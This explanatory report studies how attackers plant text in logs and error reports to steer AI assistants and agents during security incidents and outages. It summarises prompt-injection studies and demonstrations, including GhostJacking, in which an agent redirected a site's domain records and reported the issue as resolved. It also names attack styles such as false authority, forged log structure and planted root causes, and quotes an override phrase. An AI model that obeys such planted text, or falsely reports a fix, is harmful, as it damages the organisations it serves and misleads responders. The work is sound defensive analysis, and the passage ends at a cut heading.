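# AI assistants as a social engineering channel during time-pressured emergency response

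## What do AI assistants do in an emergency, and where can an attacker reach them?

An AI assistant is a language-model system that answers questions, summarises material or recommends what to do. An assistant that can also run commands or take other actions is an agent. People now use both in emergencies: security analysts during a break-in, engineers during an outage, and members of the public who have lost control of an account or live near a disaster. This gives attackers a new route for social engineering, which means deceiving people into acting against their own interest. The attacker plants text where the assistant will read it, and the person in trouble receives the attacker's suggestion as part of the assistant's answer.

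In a hypothetical case, an alert wakes an online shop's on-call engineer at three in the morning because payments are failing, and she asks the company's assistant to explain. The assistant reads the last hour of error logs and returns a short summary: the failures began at 02:40, they come from one software component, and the usual remedy is to replace it with a version from a particular download site. The time and component are correct, but the remedy comes from an intruder who caused the failures and got the recommendation into the shop's error log. The engineer has had no contact with the intruder, and nothing in the summary distinguishes his recommendation from the rest.

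### Who responds, and why they hurry

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides incident response into three functions in the third revision of its guide SP 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Detect covers finding and analysing possible attacks, Respond covers acting against a confirmed incident, and Recover covers restoring systems and operations. Many practitioners still use the 2012 edition's terms "analysis", which now falls under Detect, and "containment", which falls under Respond. In practice a responder detects, analyses, contains and recovers, often going back a stage when new evidence turns up. When NIST wrote the 2012 edition, most organisations finished response and recovery within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

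In a large organisation, the first stages belong to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its routine task is triage, deciding quickly which alerts are real and which need action first. The security firm eSentire, where Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) carried out the study *LLMs in the SOC*, divides the work in a typical way. Junior analysts do the initial triage and pass complex cases to more experienced analysts, who examine logs in depth, take malicious software apart and look for root causes. A further group oversees containment in major incidents. Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's leadership may reserve for itself the power to shut down or rebuild a critical service.

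An on-call team usually handles outages, with the engineers who run a service taking turns to answer its alerts. The engineer on shift reads the telemetry, the logs, measurements and request traces that a system records about itself, and looks for what changed. She then applies a remediation, the change that ends the incident, such as blocking an account or replacing a software version. For familiar faults she can follow a runbook, a procedure the team wrote and approved beforehand. The same engineer may diagnose the fault and make the change without involving a colleague.

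Responders hurry during an outage because the organization loses money and goodwill until it ends, and during a break-in because the intruder may be moving fast. "Breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first system to another, averaged 29 minutes in criminal intrusions in 2025, and the fastest was 27 seconds, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of its incident-response arm, Mandiant, found that the median time between a break-in and the hand-over of access to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Such hand-overs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant also found that the median intruder stayed undetected for 14 days, up from 11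 the year before. Both companies sell fast response, and their figures fit a mixed picture in which some intrusions leave the defender minutes, while in others the intruder has been inside for two weeks and another five minutes of checking would make little difference.

Workload also adds pressure. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes what two researchers found during six months in a multinational company's SOC. Analysts there moved between several platforms to complete a single task and matched up the results by hand. After a serious incident, they had to explain the root cause to lawyers and managers under tight deadlines, and everyone involved wanted a language model's help with this.

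### What assistants do at each stage

The table sets common uses of assistants beside the outside text that each use brings in.

| Stage | Typical uses of an assistant | Text that an outsider may have written |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sorting suspicious emails, explaining alerts | The emails, and names or addresses inside the alerts |
| Analyse | Interpreting commands and unfamiliar logs, writing log searches, looking up internet addresses | Commands, scripts, log entries, web pages |
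| Contain | Suggesting what to block; in a few SOCs, carrying out part of the response | Tickets and findings that carry over text from the analysis |
| Recover | Summarising causes, finding repair instructions, drafting reports | Incident records, forum posts, support pages |

Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). They collected 15 uses of language models, some in daily operation and others only imagined. Almost all the interviewees valued the models for summarising reports about new threats, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. The models appealed most to people facing a system they did not know. One interviewee had received a log from a wireless network controller that he could not understand, so he gave the model the manufacturer's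 documentation, then the log, and got a usable explanation.

Security staff disagreed about automating containment. One analyst considered it too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly blocked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

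Singh and colleagues recorded 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts asked about commands in 31% of the queries, often in the form "what does this do", and for help with wording in 22%. They made the decisions themselves. The model had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, so outside text reached it only when an analyst pasted it in. But analysts paste suspicious commands because an intruder may have written them, so attackers' text could reach even this isolated model.

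Agents read far more, and no person selects each item first. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent the researchers built during 14 months of fieldwork in a large university's SOC. The analyst supplies a ticket number, and the agent fetches the alert, searches the logs, traces the device and its owner, consults outside reputation services, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Analysts had previously spent much of their shifts copying values between browser tabs. The researchers gave the agent read-only tools, so a bad run could produce a bad report but could not change the university's systems.

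### Measured benefits

Early evidence that assistants help comes from a Microsoft study, *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024). All participants used the same Microsoft monitoring product, and a random half also had the company's security assistant inside it. They investigated a ransomware attack and a fraud run through a hijacked mailbox. They summarised the incident, analysed the attacker's scripts, answered questions about what had happened, and chose remediation steps. The trial ran once with 149 novices and once with 147 security professionals.

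Professionals with the assistant scored 9.74 out of 15 on the multiple-choice questions, against 9.07 without it, a gain of 7% that came almost entirely from the scripts. Their summaries contained 6.95 of 15 key facts on average, against 4.67. A language model graded the summaries and was not instructed to check for unsupported claims. At equal accuracy, professionals with the assistant finished about 23% sooner overall. On the response task, the one closest to containment, they took 26% longer. Edelman and colleagues attribute this to the assistant taking 20 seconds or more to open, a large share of the time on the shortest task.

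Novices gained more, answering 35% more questions correctly and working 26% faster at equal accuracy. They also believed the assistant had saved them 38 minutes, but they finished only five minutes sooner than the group without it, partly because many in that group gave up.

These results are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because Microsoft was testing its own product on tasks that matched the product's abilities, and the professionals had to work without their usual tools. The trial also did not test what happens when an intruder writes text for the assistant to read.

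A newer Microsoft trial, Bono (2025), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an AI agent on one narrow task. In it, 167 analysts each judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts worked without AI, some saw the agent's verdict and reasons, and some worked through a queue without knowing that the agent had sorted it. With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Most of that gain comes from assuming that analysts skip the emails the agent has cleared. The calculation also assumes that the agent makes no errors, as it made none on the original sample. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, the factor falls to 3.1.

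Bono also planted wrong verdicts to see whether analysts would catch them. When the agent cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI. When the agent flagged a harmless email as malicious, the two groups did about equally well. Analysts therefore showed over-reliance, which means following an assistant's wrong advice, only when the advice was reassuring. Over-reliance is part of a wider tendency to defer to machines, which psychologists call automation bias.

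The newest figures come from live work. Banstola and colleagues compared the agent's drafts with the reports that six analysts filed on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. The agent's wording reached the final report in 91% of cases, its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%. In the 34 tickets where the recommendation did not reach the report, the analyst deleted it and called for no action. No analyst added an action that the agent had not proposed. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket. That estimate relies on the analysts' recollection of how long manual work takes, the kind of judgement that Microsoft's novices got badly wrong. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent.

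### Honest mistakes and steered advice

In one of those 108 tickets, a university computer had contacted a harmless website that some malicious programs also use. The alert included a link to a page about one such program as background reading. The agent mistook this reference for a finding, and its draft reported the program as though it were on the computer. Nobody had planted anything to cause the error, and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

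An assistant's advice can be wrong by accident, or it can be steered, meaning that an outsider chose the error. The main technique for steering it is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the assistant reads, such as an email, log or web page, to change what the assistant says or does. It is called "indirect" because the attacker never types anything to the assistant. The technique works because a language model receives its user's request and the material it is reading as one run of text, and cannot reliably tell which sentences to obey. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's guidance on AI incidents lists documents, web pages and tickets among the places such text can be planted. Thurner and colleagues left attack techniques off the list of risks for their interviews, but many of the practitioners they interviewed brought up prompt injection anyway. One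 pointed out that a model on the company's own server is still a target.

Planted web content is a simpler method. The attacker publishes false pages, listings or posts for assistants to find and repeat. These don't need to contain instructions to the model. A false phone number for a bank's fraud department is enough if an assistant finds it when searching for the real one.

Advice steered by an attacker can look identical on screen to an accidental error, but the two differ over time. Accidental errors vary, and most help nobody in particular, while steered errors help the attacker, who can test planted text against a publicly available model until it works. A more capable model will probably make fewer accidental errors, but its accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how it handles text written to mislead it. To tell the two kinds of error apart, a responder needs the advice's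 provenance, the record of where the information came from and who could have written it. Fluent summaries tend to omit this. Without it, the responder can still confirm the advice through a separate channel that the attacker is unlikely to control, such as a known phone number. This out-of-band check can catch either kind of error.

### The four steps to harm

For planted text to hurt anyone, four things have to happen. The attacker's text reaches the assistant, the assistant repeats it, a person believes it, and the resulting action does damage. The chance of harm is the product of four probabilities, each taken only over the cases that got through the step before:

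P(harm) = P(reach) × P(repeat, given reach) × P(believe, given repeat) × P(damage, given belief)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the intruder in the online shop gets his text in front of the assistant in half of his attempts. On other nights the engineer queries a different log. When the text does arrive, the assistant repeats it 40% of the time. The engineer believes half of the answers that contain it, and half of the resulting actions do damage, because the company's network blocks some downloads. Then

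0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

or one attempt in twenty.

Laboratory studies mostly report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the assistant produces the output the attacker wanted. Researchers usually place the planted text directly in the assistant's input and count the answers that repeat it. Such trials don't test whether an attacker could get the text to the assistant or whether anyone would believe the answer. If a laboratory found a success rate of 90% for the shop's assistant, the 0.4 would become 0.9, but the chance of harm would rise only to about 0.11.

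The product can also understate the risk, because it describes a single attempt and planting text takes little effort. Twenty independent attempts at 5% each give a 64% chance that at least one does damage (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts on one team are not independent, since engineers who catch the first will look for others.

A belief rate from ordinary use cannot simply fill the gap in the formula either. The university analysts kept 69% of their agent's recommendations during normal operation, but the rate for planted advice could be higher or lower, probably depending on what the advice is. Those analysts often struck out actions and never added one, and Bono's analysts were worse at catching a false all-clear but no worse at catching a false alarm. Both results suggest that analysts would accept a planted "this is harmless" more readily than a planted "install this".

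When an agent acts without review, an attack can succeed without a person believing it, so that factor no longer applies. In the shop, the chance of harm per attempt would double to 0.10. Microsoft's phishing agent already works this way for emails it classifies as harmless, closing those reports without an analyst looking at them.

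## How do attackers steer an assistant through security logs?

An intruder supplies part of every log entry that records his activity. When a browser requests a page, the web server records the requested address and the browser's identifier, a short text giving its name and version. A login page records the username that someone tried. Logging software usually stores these values unchanged, because analysts need the original text to recognise an attack. The sender can falsify them. A program can pose as a browser and send a paragraph of English in place of the identifier, and an assistant that reads the log will read that paragraph alongside the evidence.

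| Part of a log entry | Who chooses the value |
|---|---|
| Time of the event | The defender's system |
| Network address the request came from | The defender's system, from the connection |
| Web address requested, and data sent with it | The sender |
| Browser identifier | The sender |
| Username tried at a login page | The sender |
| Internet name looked up | Whoever makes the lookup |
| Name of a file in cloud storage | Whoever creates or requests the file |

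An intruder can influence the first two values, for instance by connecting from another network, but he cannot write sentences in them. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) make the same distinction in cloud providers' logs, which they call "partly adversary authored". They built a prototype agent that investigates contacts with a decoy, a storage area that no legitimate user has a reason to open. A decoy produces few false alarms, but if it accepts files, an intruder can use it to write text that he expects a defender to read. The prototype groups events using only the values that the provider generates. It does not yet isolate the intruder's text before the model reads it, a step that Manivannan and Alharthi consider a precondition for real use.

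An attacker can plant text in logs more easily than in web pages or documents, where he has to wait for someone to retrieve it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that logs record hostile traffic by design, so one request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it. During triage, analysts ask their assistant about suspicious entries, so an attacker may benefit from making his entries look suspicious to get the assistant to read them.

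### A phishing link in a log summary

The security company Tenable showed the method on Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's commercial assistant for its cloud customers, whose functions include explaining log entries. Tenable's researchers noticed that the assistant worked from the raw text of the logs and wondered whether it would follow instructions in them (*The Trifecta*, 2025).

Researchers set up a small web-facing program for a mock victim and sent it a request with instructions in the browser identifier. Google's logging service stored the request. Acting as the defender, the researchers then opened the log and clicked "Explain this log entry". Gemini's explanation contained their message and a link to a phishing page, a page that imitates a trustworthy site to steal passwords.

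The defender had little reason for suspicion, because the link appeared in Google's own summary and the interface hid the planted text unless the user expanded a section called "Additional prompt details". Any question that made the assistant look through the logs could trigger the attack, even if the defender never selected the poisoned entry. In one of Tenable's examples, a user reports trouble with some requests to a service and asks what is happening, much as an on-call engineer would at the start of an outage.

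The attacker needed no account with the victim's company, and Tenable noted that he could send the same request to many public services at once. Tenable also said the attacker should be able to have the assistant look up weaknesses in the victim's cloud systems and put the answers in a link, but did not demonstrate this.

Tenable reported the problem on 19 December 2024, and Google confirmed it two weeks later. Tenable's advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, rates the risk as medium and records that Google declared the issue fixed on 5 March 2025. Google had stopped the assistant from rendering hyperlinks in log summaries. An address that could once be hidden behind harmless words such as "see this link" now appears in full as plain text, so the defender can see where it leads and cannot open it with a single click.

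This fix takes effect when a person decides whether to follow the link. It does not stop an attacker's text from reaching the assistant or the assistant from repeating it. It also would not affect a planted statement that an alert is harmless, since that needs no link. Tenable's demonstration does not show how large the risk is. It gives no success rate, and the researchers played the victim themselves, so they did not have to deceive anyone.

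### Which planted text works

Pandey and Bhujang measured success rates for one small model, GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. They generated artificial logs in the format of two public research collections. The malicious entries recorded common attacks, such as password guessing and attempts to slip commands into a website's database. The researchers planted text in one field written by an outsider in each malicious entry and did not change the harmless entries.

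They tried four kinds of text:

- Plain override commands told the model to ignore its instructions.
- False claims of authority posed as notes from security staff who had already cleared the event.
- Forged structure imitated the formatting that marks the end of a log, followed by a ready-made verdict.
- Disguised text imitated encoded data.

The model had to label a log entry as malicious or benign, summarise it, and recommend a remediation. It did this under four levels of defence. Under naive prompting, it received the log fields with no warning. Under structured prompting, it received each field marked off, with a warning that the contents were untrusted data. The third level added a filter that replaced suspicious keywords before the model received the log. The fourth kept the structured prompt, dropped the filter, and restricted the model's output to prepared answers.

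Pandey and Bhujang combined four kinds of text, four defences and three tasks into 48 conditions, each with 200 logs, 120 of them malicious. They counted an attack on a label as successful when the model called a malicious log benign, and an attack on a recommendation as successful when the model advised no action or argued against escalating. An attack on a summary succeeded if the summary obeyed the planted text, left out the attack recorded in the log, or ended in a false all-clear.

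Plain override commands never got a malicious log labelled benign, under any defence. Disguised text failed in all 12 of its conditions. The other two kinds often worked:

| Task | Planted text | Naive prompting | Structured prompting | Structured prompting and keyword filter | Structured prompting and prepared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
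| Label | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Remediation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Remediation | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

With 120 malicious logs per condition, each figure carries a margin of roughly seven to nine percentage points, so the small differences mean little.

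Averaged over all tasks and all kinds of text, the attacks' success rate fell from 26.6% under naive prompting to 11.8% with prepared answers, the strongest defence on that measure. The average makes every defence look better than it is, because half of it comes from two kinds of text that seldom worked anywhere. For false authority and forged structure alone, the rate fell from about 51% to about 24%. Attackers who can test their text beforehand will use what works, so these higher rates are probably closer to what a defender faces.

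No defence worked best in every case. Against false authority, the model mislabelled 15% of malicious logs with structured prompting alone and 33% when it also had to choose from prepared answers. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that restricting the answers comes too late, after the model has read the false claim, and that a forced choice tips doubtful cases towards "benign", but they did not test this explanation. They also do not report how often the model flagged the 80 harmless logs in each condition, so it is unclear whether any defence lowered the attacks' success rate by making the model more suspicious of everything.

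An intruder who can hide one log entry may still fail to hide the break-in, because a break-in usually leaves many entries and an analyst may need only one of them. If the model labels each entry separately and the attempts are independent, an intruder who succeeds 68% of the time has about a 15% chance of hiding five entries (0.68⁵). Repetition helps an intruder who wants to deliver something, such as Tenable's phishing link, because only one attempt has to work. The number of entries matters less when the assistant reads them all together, since a single planted verdict might then influence the whole answer.

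Such results go out of date quickly, as the plain override commands show. Besides testing the real model, Pandey and Bhujang ran a simple simulation based on success rates from earlier research on prompt injection. The simulation predicted that override commands would hide 92% of malicious logs from an undefended model, but the real figure was zero. Model developers had presumably trained against that well-known wording. The figures for false authority may go out of date just as fast, and a team that tests only the familiar override command will be reassured about an attack that no longer matters.

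### Why summaries fail more often than labels

Under naive prompting, attacks succeeded on 38% of summaries on average and on 21% of labels. The gap comes from forged structure, which corrupted 96% of summaries but only 17% of labels. False authority was more effective against labels.

Planted text can affect a summary in more ways than it can affect a label. To mislabel the log of a database attack, the model has to call the attacker's recorded commands benign. In a summary, it also decides which facts matter, which to leave out and how confident to sound, and planted text can shift any of these choices. Forged structure seems to work especially well against summaries. It imitates the end of the log and supplies a finished conclusion, which the model writes its summary around. In one case Pandey and Bhujang describe, the log contained an unmistakable database attack, but the model reported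 routine application traffic.

The scoring could explain part of the gap, but not most of it. A summary counted as corrupted if it only left out the attack, while a label had to be plainly wrong. Pandey and Bhujang also counted labels that the model had only softened, and these stayed below 8% in every condition. Including them would raise the rate of corrupted labels under forged structure to 25% at most. The gap also can't be explained by the model writing poor summaries in general, because it never left out the attack when the planted text was of the disguised kind.

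Almost none of the corrupted summaries contained a false label, so a monitoring program that looked for wrongly cleared alerts would have missed nearly all of them. When the attack used forged structure and there was no defence, 96% of the summaries were corrupted, but Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit "benign" labels. The example they print does call the entry benign, so the zero probably depends on how they recognised a label.

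People also have trouble catching omissions. An analyst can check a false statement because it names something specific, such as a computer that the summary blames. With an omission, she has nothing to look up, so she can find it only by reading the original log, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Bono's analysts had similar trouble with the agent's false all-clears. Pandey and Bhujang did not show their summaries to any analysts, so we don't know what share of analysts would have gone back to the log.

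### A larger test with three models

A second study suggests that the weakness extends beyond one small model. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, assembled 12,847 log entries, a fifth of them with planted text, and tested three language models in commercial use. The planted text aimed to hide an intruder's activity, raise false alarms, extract information, or take over the whole answer. Without special defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% in the worst case.

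That is about three times Pandey and Bhujang's average of 26.6%, but their average includes two kinds of text that seldom worked and covers only attempts to play down an attack. Raising a false alarm or inserting a sentence may well be easier than getting a model to overlook evidence of an attack. The fairest comparison is probably with the forged structure that corrupted 96% of summaries, and both results show that an undefended assistant fails most of the time.

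Karanjai and colleagues had more success with defences. They filtered the input, strengthened the model's instructions and checked its output. Together these measures stopped 90.4% of the attacks that had previously succeeded, but 8.4% of attempts still succeeded. Filtering alone looks weaker, since an attack designed to evade filters that examine each log entry in isolation succeeded 76.4% of the time. Neither group of researchers reduced the attack success rate to zero, and both recommend that people keep reviewing important decisions.

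Karanjai and colleagues call the underlying problem a "confused deputy", a long-standing computer security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate powers on their behalf. An assistant that can only write summaries has few powers to misuse, so the more serious cases involve agents, which can also take actions.

### When the assistant can also act

In August 2026, three researchers from the Israeli start-up Tenet Security presented such a case at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. They call the technique GhostJacking, and their talk was titled "Your WAF Blocked Us, That Was The Exploit" (Callahan, *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*). A WAF, or web application firewall, inspects requests to a website and blocks hostile ones.

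The demonstration used a firewall from Cloudflare, which handles about a fifth of all web traffic. The firewall correctly blocked the researchers' request and logged it word for word, including text that posed as a technical finding about the site's domain settings. An analyst then asked an AI agent to review the blocked requests. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent redirected the site's domain records to a domain the attacker controlled and reported the issue as resolved. The change could divert the site owner's email as well as visitors to the site.

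SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 model. If that means nine successes in ten trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

GhostJacking depends on the agent's permissions. The agent could both read text from outsiders and change the company's settings, so it needed no new access to do the damage, and security software had no break-in to detect. Jeff Brown, a faculty member at the research firm IANS, said in the firm's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) that with such an agent, "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line".

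Tenet demonstrated variants of the attack against Datadog and Sentry, two services that collect error reports from websites and applications. Both use keys that often appear in public web pages, and an outsider with a key can submit a false report. Agents that read the false reports ran the attacker's commands, much as an engineer might apply a false repair during an outage. Hackread's *Agentjacking* covers an earlier version of the Sentry attack. In the newer version, Sentry's own AI assistant, Seer, read the report and presented the planted repair as its own conclusion. A second agent, which trusted Seer and could no longer see that the repair came from an outsider, carried it out.

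Estimates of how many organisations are exposed vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* claims that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are vulnerable, citing figures that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A company that uses either service is exposed only if it also lets an agent read the logs and act on them. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare arrangement, six of them confirmed members of the Fortune 500. The real number may be higher, since some arrangements are surely invisible from outside, but nothing published supports the claim that half are vulnerable. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* says that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests. Tenet also sells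 protection for AI agents, so it gains from alarm about them.

The researchers reported their findings to the three companies in June. They told SC Media that the common pattern is not a bug the platforms can fix, because a log has to record what outsiders send. Cloudflare has since described a more cautious arrangement for its own security service, in which conventional software gathers the evidence, AI agents analyse it, and human analysts receive the recommendations (Cloudflare, 2026, *Building an evidence-grounded agentic security operations harness on Cloudflare*).

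Tenet likewise advises companies to have a person approve every command before an agent runs it. The attack would then depend on whether that person believes the request. She would see her own company's agent asking to fix a problem it had found in the company's logs.

### The dispute over GrafanaGhost

In April 2026, there was a public disagreement about whether users get any warning in such a situation. Grafana, a widely used program for displaying measurements and logs from many sources, includes an AI assistant. On 7 April, Sasi Levi of Noma Security published an attack he called GrafanaGhost. The attacker planted text where the assistant would read it, which led the assistant to request an image from the attacker's server, and that request carried private data. SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* quotes Noma's claim that this happened "with zero user interaction".

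Grafana Labs, which makes the program, fixed a fault in how it displayed images but rejected Noma's description of the attack. In CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*, Grafana's security chief, Joe McManus, said that a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow malicious instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had pointed them out. Noma maintained that the attack took fewer than two steps and that the user saw no warning, according to a summary on daily.dev.

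Both companies say they know of no real attack that used the flaw. Bradley Smith, a security executive at BeyondTrust, thought the danger depended on how a company had set up its network. In comments to Hackread for *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection*, he suggested it might be "mostly hype" for well-protected companies.

GrafanaGhost was an attempt to steal data rather than to mislead a responder, so it provides little evidence of how often steered advice succeeds. The disagreement is still relevant to social engineering because it concerns whether the attack depended on the user. Noma's account is that the user had no decision to make, while Grafana's is that the assistant recognised the planted instructions and warned the user, who would have had to overrule it several times for the attack to succeed. A responder in a hurry might do that, but none of the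 experiments with planted logs included a hurried responder.

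## How do attackers steer an assistant during an outage?

An engineer in an outage wants to know what to change, whereas an analyst who asks an assistant about a suspicious log entry usually wants to know whether an attack took place. The assistant's answer to the engineer normally leads to a repair, so an attacker who can influence the diagnosis may get the company to damage its own system.

### From alert to repair

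Engineers call this use of AI "AIOps", short for AI for IT operations. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) divides an outage agent's work into three stages. First, something activates the agent, usually an alert sent by monitoring software when a measurement crosses a limit, such as too many failed page requests in a minute. A user can also report a problem by ticket or chat, and some companies run the agent on a schedule. The agent then analyses the incident by requesting telemetry over several rounds. Finally, it names a root cause and proposes a repair, which either an engineer reviews and applies or a second agent carries out.

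*SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for outage agents, gives the agent 19 tools, with which it can read alerts, measurements, logs, request traces, a map of the company's services and the source code. Forty-four rules raise the alerts, and the agent has to work out which ones share a cause. It records its diagnosis and the state of the repair in an incident report.

As with security logs, an outsider's only option is to do things that the company's programs will record. Causing errors works best, because programs tend to log failed operations in detail.

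### A false cause with a repair attached

The attacker in Pasquini and colleagues' study has no account with the company and knows nothing about its assistant. He studies the company's public website to learn what software it runs, then sends requests that fail. Through these requests, he plants a short text in the error records that gives a false cause that fits the errors and suggests a harmful repair. He does not know whether a person will review the proposal, so he picks a repair that looks like something an engineer might do, such as returning to an earlier version of a program.

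Attackers use text of this kind to supply the cause and repair that the agent is already looking for, rather than instructing it to abandon its task. Pasquini and colleagues call this method "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking is the tendency of AI systems to satisfy a goal by a shortcut their designers did not intend, and here an attacker plants the shortcut.

The failed requests can also start the emergency, because enough of them raise the alert that activates the agent. The attacker can therefore choose what the incident appears to be about and when it begins, such as on a holiday or at three in the morning, when one tired engineer is on call. An intruder who plants text in an ordinary log has to wait until someone asks about that log. Pasquini and colleagues did not study how attackers might time the alert, but nothing in their method limits when it can be raised.

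The attacker has less control over timing if the agent runs on a schedule, because he has to plant errors in the telemetry and wait for the next run. He has the most control when outsiders can file tickets, because he can describe the problem in his own words.

The errors behind an alert raised this way are real, and the monitoring software counts them correctly. In one run on a test social network, the failed requests set off an alert about the site's availability. The agent checked network errors, lost data and memory use, then opened the web server's log and found the planted text, which gave repair advice where a username should have been. Despite this oddity, the agent accepted the text. It reported that the web server was too old for the site's encryption settings and recommended an upgrade from a download source the attacker had named. Anyone who controls such a source can put their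 own programs on the machines that install from it.

### The 180 trials

Pasquini and colleagues attacked three test applications: the social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They used two agent designs from an established benchmark, and ran each on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. ReAct alternates between reasoning and action, while Flash also supervises the workflow and uses lessons from past failures. The attacker wanted one of three repairs: adding a software source the attacker controlled, returning a program to a version with known security flaws, or weakening a security setting. The researchers tried each of the 36 combinations five times. An attack succeeded if the agent proposed the repair the attacker wanted.

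On average, 90% of the attacks succeeded.

| What varied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Return to a flawed version 93%, new software source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

Unlike most attack success rates, this 90% also reflects whether the planted text reached the assistant, since it had to get there through the application's public pages. The figure therefore combines the first two of the four steps to harm. With the invented rates of 50% for belief and 50% for damage from the online shop example, the chance of harm per attempt becomes

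0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225

or more than one in five, compared with one in twenty before.

Agents recognised the attack in only about a fifth of the runs where the attack failed. Most failures had other causes. The hotel service recorded outsiders' text only as part of web addresses, which garbled it, and agents often ignored the result. The shop produced so much other telemetry that the agent sometimes never opened a planted entry.

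Ordinary injection text did much worse. The researchers took ten standard phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and attached the same kind of harmful repair to them. They tried each phrase three times on the social network with ReAct and GPT-4o, the combination that had seemed easiest to attack. Every attempt failed. The agent identified a malicious visitor and proposed countermeasures in 54% of the attempts, and it ignored the text and looked for another cause in 43%. Pandey and Bhujang got the same result with override commands in security logs.

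The stronger model, GPT-4.1, resisted about 14 of the 90 attacks against it, while GPT-4o resisted about four. Pasquini and colleagues think GPT-4.1 more often detected that the planted entries made no sense in context. Even against the most resistant combination, Flash with GPT-4.1, 82% of attacks succeeded. When the researchers ran that combination on a schedule, with no alert, 11 of 15 attacks succeeded. Fifteen runs are too few to show whether the missing alert made a difference.

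A language model decided whether each proposed repair matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes. This check rules out a very high error rate, but it could have missed an error rate of several percent.

The same agents were much less successful with real faults. In a separate test without any attack, Flash with GPT-4.1 completed half of its 36 runs. It detected a problem in eight of nine runs and repaired the fault in four of nine, but diagnosed it correctly in none of nine. This may partly explain why it accepted a planted cause so readily. Genuine telemetry seldom contains a finished explanation, and an agent that struggles to work one out would be more likely to use one it finds.

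The applications had no real fault during the attacks, so the agent had no true cause to find. A planted explanation might be less effective in a real outage, where it would compete with evidence of the actual cause. But an attacker who starts the emergency himself doesn't face that competition.

### True details in a false diagnosis

Agents often added facts of their own to the planted diagnosis. In the social network run, the attacker's text blamed the web server for the failures without giving its version. The agent looked up the version in use and reported it as part of the cause. An outsider could not have supplied that detail from public information.

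The agent has surrounded the report's main claim with facts from the company's own systems. The report no longer looks like something a stranger could have written, and it is harder to reject because reviewers commonly test a report by checking its details. An engineer who checks this one will find that the version number is correct and that the errors occurred at the stated time on the named component. None of this supports the claim she has to judge, that the old version causes the errors and the proposed upgrade will end them.

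Pasquini and colleagues expect such details to help a harmful proposal get past both human and automated reviewers. This is reasonable, but they did not show the reports to any engineers. They assume that a realistic repair can be approved and measure only whether the agent proposes it.

### Eight models, one set of logs

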